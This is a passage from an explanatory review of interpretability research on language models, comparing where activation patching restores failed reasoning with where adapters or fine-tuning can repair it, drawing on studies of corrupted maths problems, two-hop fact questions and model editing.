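To test for causality, they used activation patching on problems that a model solved only when the text was clean. They ran the corrupted version, replaced one layer's values with those from the clean run, and counted how many failures became correct answers. Replacing the values at all layers gave a ceiling, and inserting random noise gave a floor. If the full replacement corrected fewer than 80 per cent of failures, they treated the model's results as exploratory. Of the five models, only Phi-3.5 (100 per cent, from 50 problems) and Llama-3 (90 per cent, from 100 problems) met this threshold.

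To repair the model, they froze it and added adapters, which are small trainable modules, to about five neighbouring layers at a time. They trained the adapters on corrupted problems paired with correct solutions.

The table gives the rank correlation between each pair of measures across layers. A value of 1 means that two measures rank the layers in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in reverse order.

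| Model | Sensitivity and causality | Sensitivity and repair | Causality and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −0.88 | −0.55 | +0.48 |
| Llama-3 | −0.72 | +0.63 | −0.64 |
| Mistral | −0.75 | +0.69 | −0.73 |
| Gemma-2 | +0.39 | +0.09 | +0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 | +0.03 | +0.41 | −0.17 |

In the two models that passed the check, the layers whose values changed most were generally not the ones where restoring them helped most. Restoration worked best in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 of Llama-3. The method may explain part of this early peak, because replacing an early layer's values also corrects the later layers. The correlation for Phi-3.5 is puzzling, since Labiosa and colleagues describe both its sensitivity and its patching results as high in the early layers, which would normally make the correlation positive.

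The evidence that the layers causing the failure differ from those that can be repaired is weaker. The correlation between causality and repair was positive in Phi-3.5 and negative in Llama-3, and neither differed significantly from zero. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations.

### Where the adapters did least harm

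The adapter results give a more direct comparison. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on corrupted problems for the three models that Labiosa and colleagues considered suitable for evaluation.

| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −4.0 |
| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen2.5) | −5.3 | – | −7.8 |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
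| 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen2.5) | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 27–31 (24–27 in Qwen2.5) | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −9.9 | −13.6 |

Labiosa and colleagues' figures support the claim that the layers picked out by patching are not the best places for an adapter, but not their stronger conclusion that these layers are the worst. In Phi-3.5, adapters in the early layers lowered the score by about 1 point, while the worst result came from layers 10 to 14, above the range where patching worked best. In a later run on Llama-3, adapters in layers 10 to 14 lowered the score by 12.2 points, more than adapters in any early window did.

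The experiment also provides little evidence about where a repair could succeed, because hardly any repair did. The largest gain was 1.1 points. Adapters in every layer lowered accuracy on clean problems too, by 8 to 14 points, so the training procedure itself may have been harmful.

The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to early adapters altering the input to every layer above them, even on clean problems. When they measured this disturbance, it was largest for the earliest adapters. But accuracy fell most with adapters in the middle layers, so the disturbance can't be the whole explanation.

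An earlier version of the experiment seemed to show large gains. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but the test stopped them after 100 tokens, so many never reached a final answer and the scoring program treated their output as empty. Adapters that made a model write less therefore appeared to improve its mathematics. With a limit of 512 tokens, one apparent gain of 7.3 points in Phi-3.5 became a loss of 3.5, and a gain of 11.6 points in Qwen2.5 became a loss of 7.5. Labiosa and colleagues recommend a control matched for the length of the generated text.

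### Why restoring and training can disagree

Patching supplies the exact clean value for each problem. An adapter has the much harder task of learning a single correction that works on new problems and leaves clean ones alone. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) therefore treats restoration by patching as an upper bound on what adapting the same component could achieve.

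That bound need not hold in a network with skip connections. Suppose a component normally adds u to values that now carry an error e from an earlier layer. Restoring the component's clean output adds u and leaves the error in place. Training could make the component add u − e instead, which removes the error. A component can therefore look unimportant in a patching test even though retraining it would repair the failure.

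Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a clearer separation between the layers that cause a behaviour and the layers where editing can change it. They took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J reproduced correctly, and used a form of patching to find the layers where restoring clean values best recovered each fact. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to replace the fact with a false one. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. However, edits at every tested layer except the last achieved over 96 per cent of the possible change on average, which left little variation for the patching results to explain.

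Patching and repair agree somewhat better in *Fragile Reasoning*, where Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed names or number formats in mathematics problems, for example writing "5 dollars" for "$5", and studied problems that a model then got wrong. The table shows how many of these failures each method corrected.

| Model | Patching one layer | Fine-tuning selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 71.7% | 11.3% |
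| Mistral | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Llama-3 had the best patching result and the best repair result, but the other two models ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. Han and colleagues did not fine-tune a matched set of other layers in the same model, so Llama-3 may be easier to repair whichever layers are trained. They also counted only corrected failures, whereas Labiosa and colleagues measured accuracy on all the corrupted problems, where an adapter that fixes some answers can still lower overall accuracy by spoiling others.

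### When the second step comes too late

Sometimes a failure comes from the order in which layers compute things, so neither the features nor the later layers are faulty on their own. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied this with two-step questions, such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". To answer without writing out the steps, a model must first find the intermediate answer, John Lennon, and then find Yoko Ono.

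They trained small transformers on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-step questions. The models learned every fact on its own, but 5 per cent of the facts never appeared in a two-step training question. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test combined pairs of facts from that 5 per cent. An ordinary eight-layer transformer scored zero on it, however long it trained. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same failure after 2 million training steps, although its model fitted the training data in about 14,000.

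Kohli and colleagues applied the model's unembedding to the features at each layer to see when the intermediate answer emerged. With familiar facts, it became readable at layer 5. With unfamiliar facts, it became readable only at layer 7, which left almost no layers for the second step, and the final answer never became readable.

Reusing the same layers reduced the problem. Kohli and colleagues built a four-layer model and varied how many times the input passed through its layers. The model failed the OOD test with one pass and began to succeed with two, which take as much computation as eight ordinary layers. With four passes, it learned the task in fewer than a third as many epochs. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies for a similar model whose upper four layers share their weights with the lower four.

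| Step that uses an unfamiliar fact | Ordinary model | Model with reused layers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Perfect | 100% |
| First only | Partial success | 97% |
| Second only | Near chance | 97% |
| Both | Near chance | 84% |

On questions in ordinary language, the model with reused layers scored 79 per cent when only the second fact was unfamiliar and 66 per cent when both were.

The third row of the table shows that a late intermediate answer can't be the whole explanation. When only the second fact is unfamiliar, the intermediate answer comes from a familiar fact and should be ready in time, yet the ordinary model still fails. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) could read 99.8 per cent of intermediate answers from unfamiliar facts at layer 5 late in training, but questions with an unfamiliar second fact still failed. Wang and colleagues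 explain both cases by proposing that the lower layers store every fact, while the upper layers store only facts that training used as a second step. Reusing layers makes the lower layers' facts available for both steps.

### What freezing and retraining would find

If an experimenter froze layers 1 to 5 of the ordinary model and retrained layers 6 to 8 on two-step questions with unfamiliar facts, the result would probably depend on how they chose the test questions.

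If the test questions are new but their second facts also appeared in retraining, the upper layers can learn those facts and the repair should work. The experimenter would attribute the gap to the upper layers. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because the test would not detect that the lower layers already held those facts, or that the model failed because it could not reuse them.

The repair would probably fail if retraining never used the test's second facts as second steps. Ye and colleagues kept some facts out of second steps throughout training, and their model consistently failed questions that needed those facts as second steps, although it could use them as first steps. An experimenter who saw the repair fail might blame the frozen features, even if those features contained the right intermediate answer.

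In a similar experiment, Zhang and colleagues followed ordinary training by training only layer 5 and above on the unfamiliar single facts, which they supplied as internal features instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question the model had failed, without any new two-step examples. This supports the view that the upper layers lacked the facts.

But researchers can also repair the failure by changing the training data instead of reusing layers. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that two-step reasoning recovers when training includes examples that map an entity to itself. Training the upper layers, changing the architecture and adding data can each relieve the failure, so the success of one repair does not show that its target is the only cause.

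The evidence that failures occur because a step happens too late in the network is less consistent for pretrained language models. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that copying a later layer's features back into an earlier layer often lets the model correctly answer two-step questions it had got wrong, perhaps because it gives the model another chance to look up the second fact. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) instead attributes the benefit to stronger recall in the early layers.

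Comparison with a control weakens the result further. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) compared the method with a control that copied features from a prompt with a different answer. In one run, copying from layer 19 to layer 10 beat its control by 8.8 points (40.0 per cent accuracy against 31.2), while copying from layer 16 to layer 13 beat its control by only 2.8. In another run, copying from layer 16 to layer 13 had the larger advantage, 7.6 points against 1.4 for layer 19 to layer 10. The best pair of layers changed between runs, so it does not show where the second step takes place.

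### When a repair is good evidence

A successful repair is better evidence when closely matched repairs fail. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, for example, Shi (2026) fine-tuned language models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could state the new facts almost perfectly, but correctly answered only about 30 per cent of two-step questions that depended on them, such as who leads that person's country.

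Shi suspected that the models still represented the old country at the point where the second step needed the new one. In Qwen2.5, he replaced the features there with those the original model computes when it reads the new country's name. Accuracy on one form of the questions rose from 21–28 per cent, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55 per cent. With features for the old country or an unrelated one, accuracy was at most 20 per cent. The second step therefore worked when it received the right features, which rules out a general inability to reason with the new fact.

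Repairing the model by training led to the same conclusion. Shi added a penalty that pulled the features towards those the model produces when it reads the new country's name, and accuracy on all the two-step questions reached 71 per cent. Accuracy was 29 per cent with a penalty that targeted the word the model should say, and 26 per cent with one that targeted the input embedding. All three methods trained on the same fact but aimed for different features, so the comparison narrows the explanation to what those features represent. It doesn't explain why ordinary fine-tuning fails to produce the features that worked best.

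This defence holds only if the matched repair had a fair chance of working. In the invented network, retraining layer 1 failed because the experimenter could change only its multiplier. A trainable constant there would have fixed the fault directly. Poor training settings can also make a repair fail. Every adapter in Mistral lowered accuracy, by 4 to 19 points, but one no longer did so when Labiosa and colleagues retrained it with a lower learning rate. A single repair can also fail because another component needs repair at the same time (a joint bottleneck).

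Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that an unfair comparison can mislead researchers about which parts of a model control its behaviour. They studied 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their features best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads did much less, which suggested that the chosen heads controlled truthfulness. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits for each set, the random heads often did just as well, and both sets nearly matched fine-tuning across all the attention layers.

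They then optimised edits to 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time, and 5 of these edits were as effective as the larger ones. An experimenter who compared a successful repair with an edit to only one random head would therefore have had about a four in five chance of seeing the random edit fail, and might then have concluded that the chosen head was special. Testing many other locations, and training equally carefully at each, guards against this mistake.
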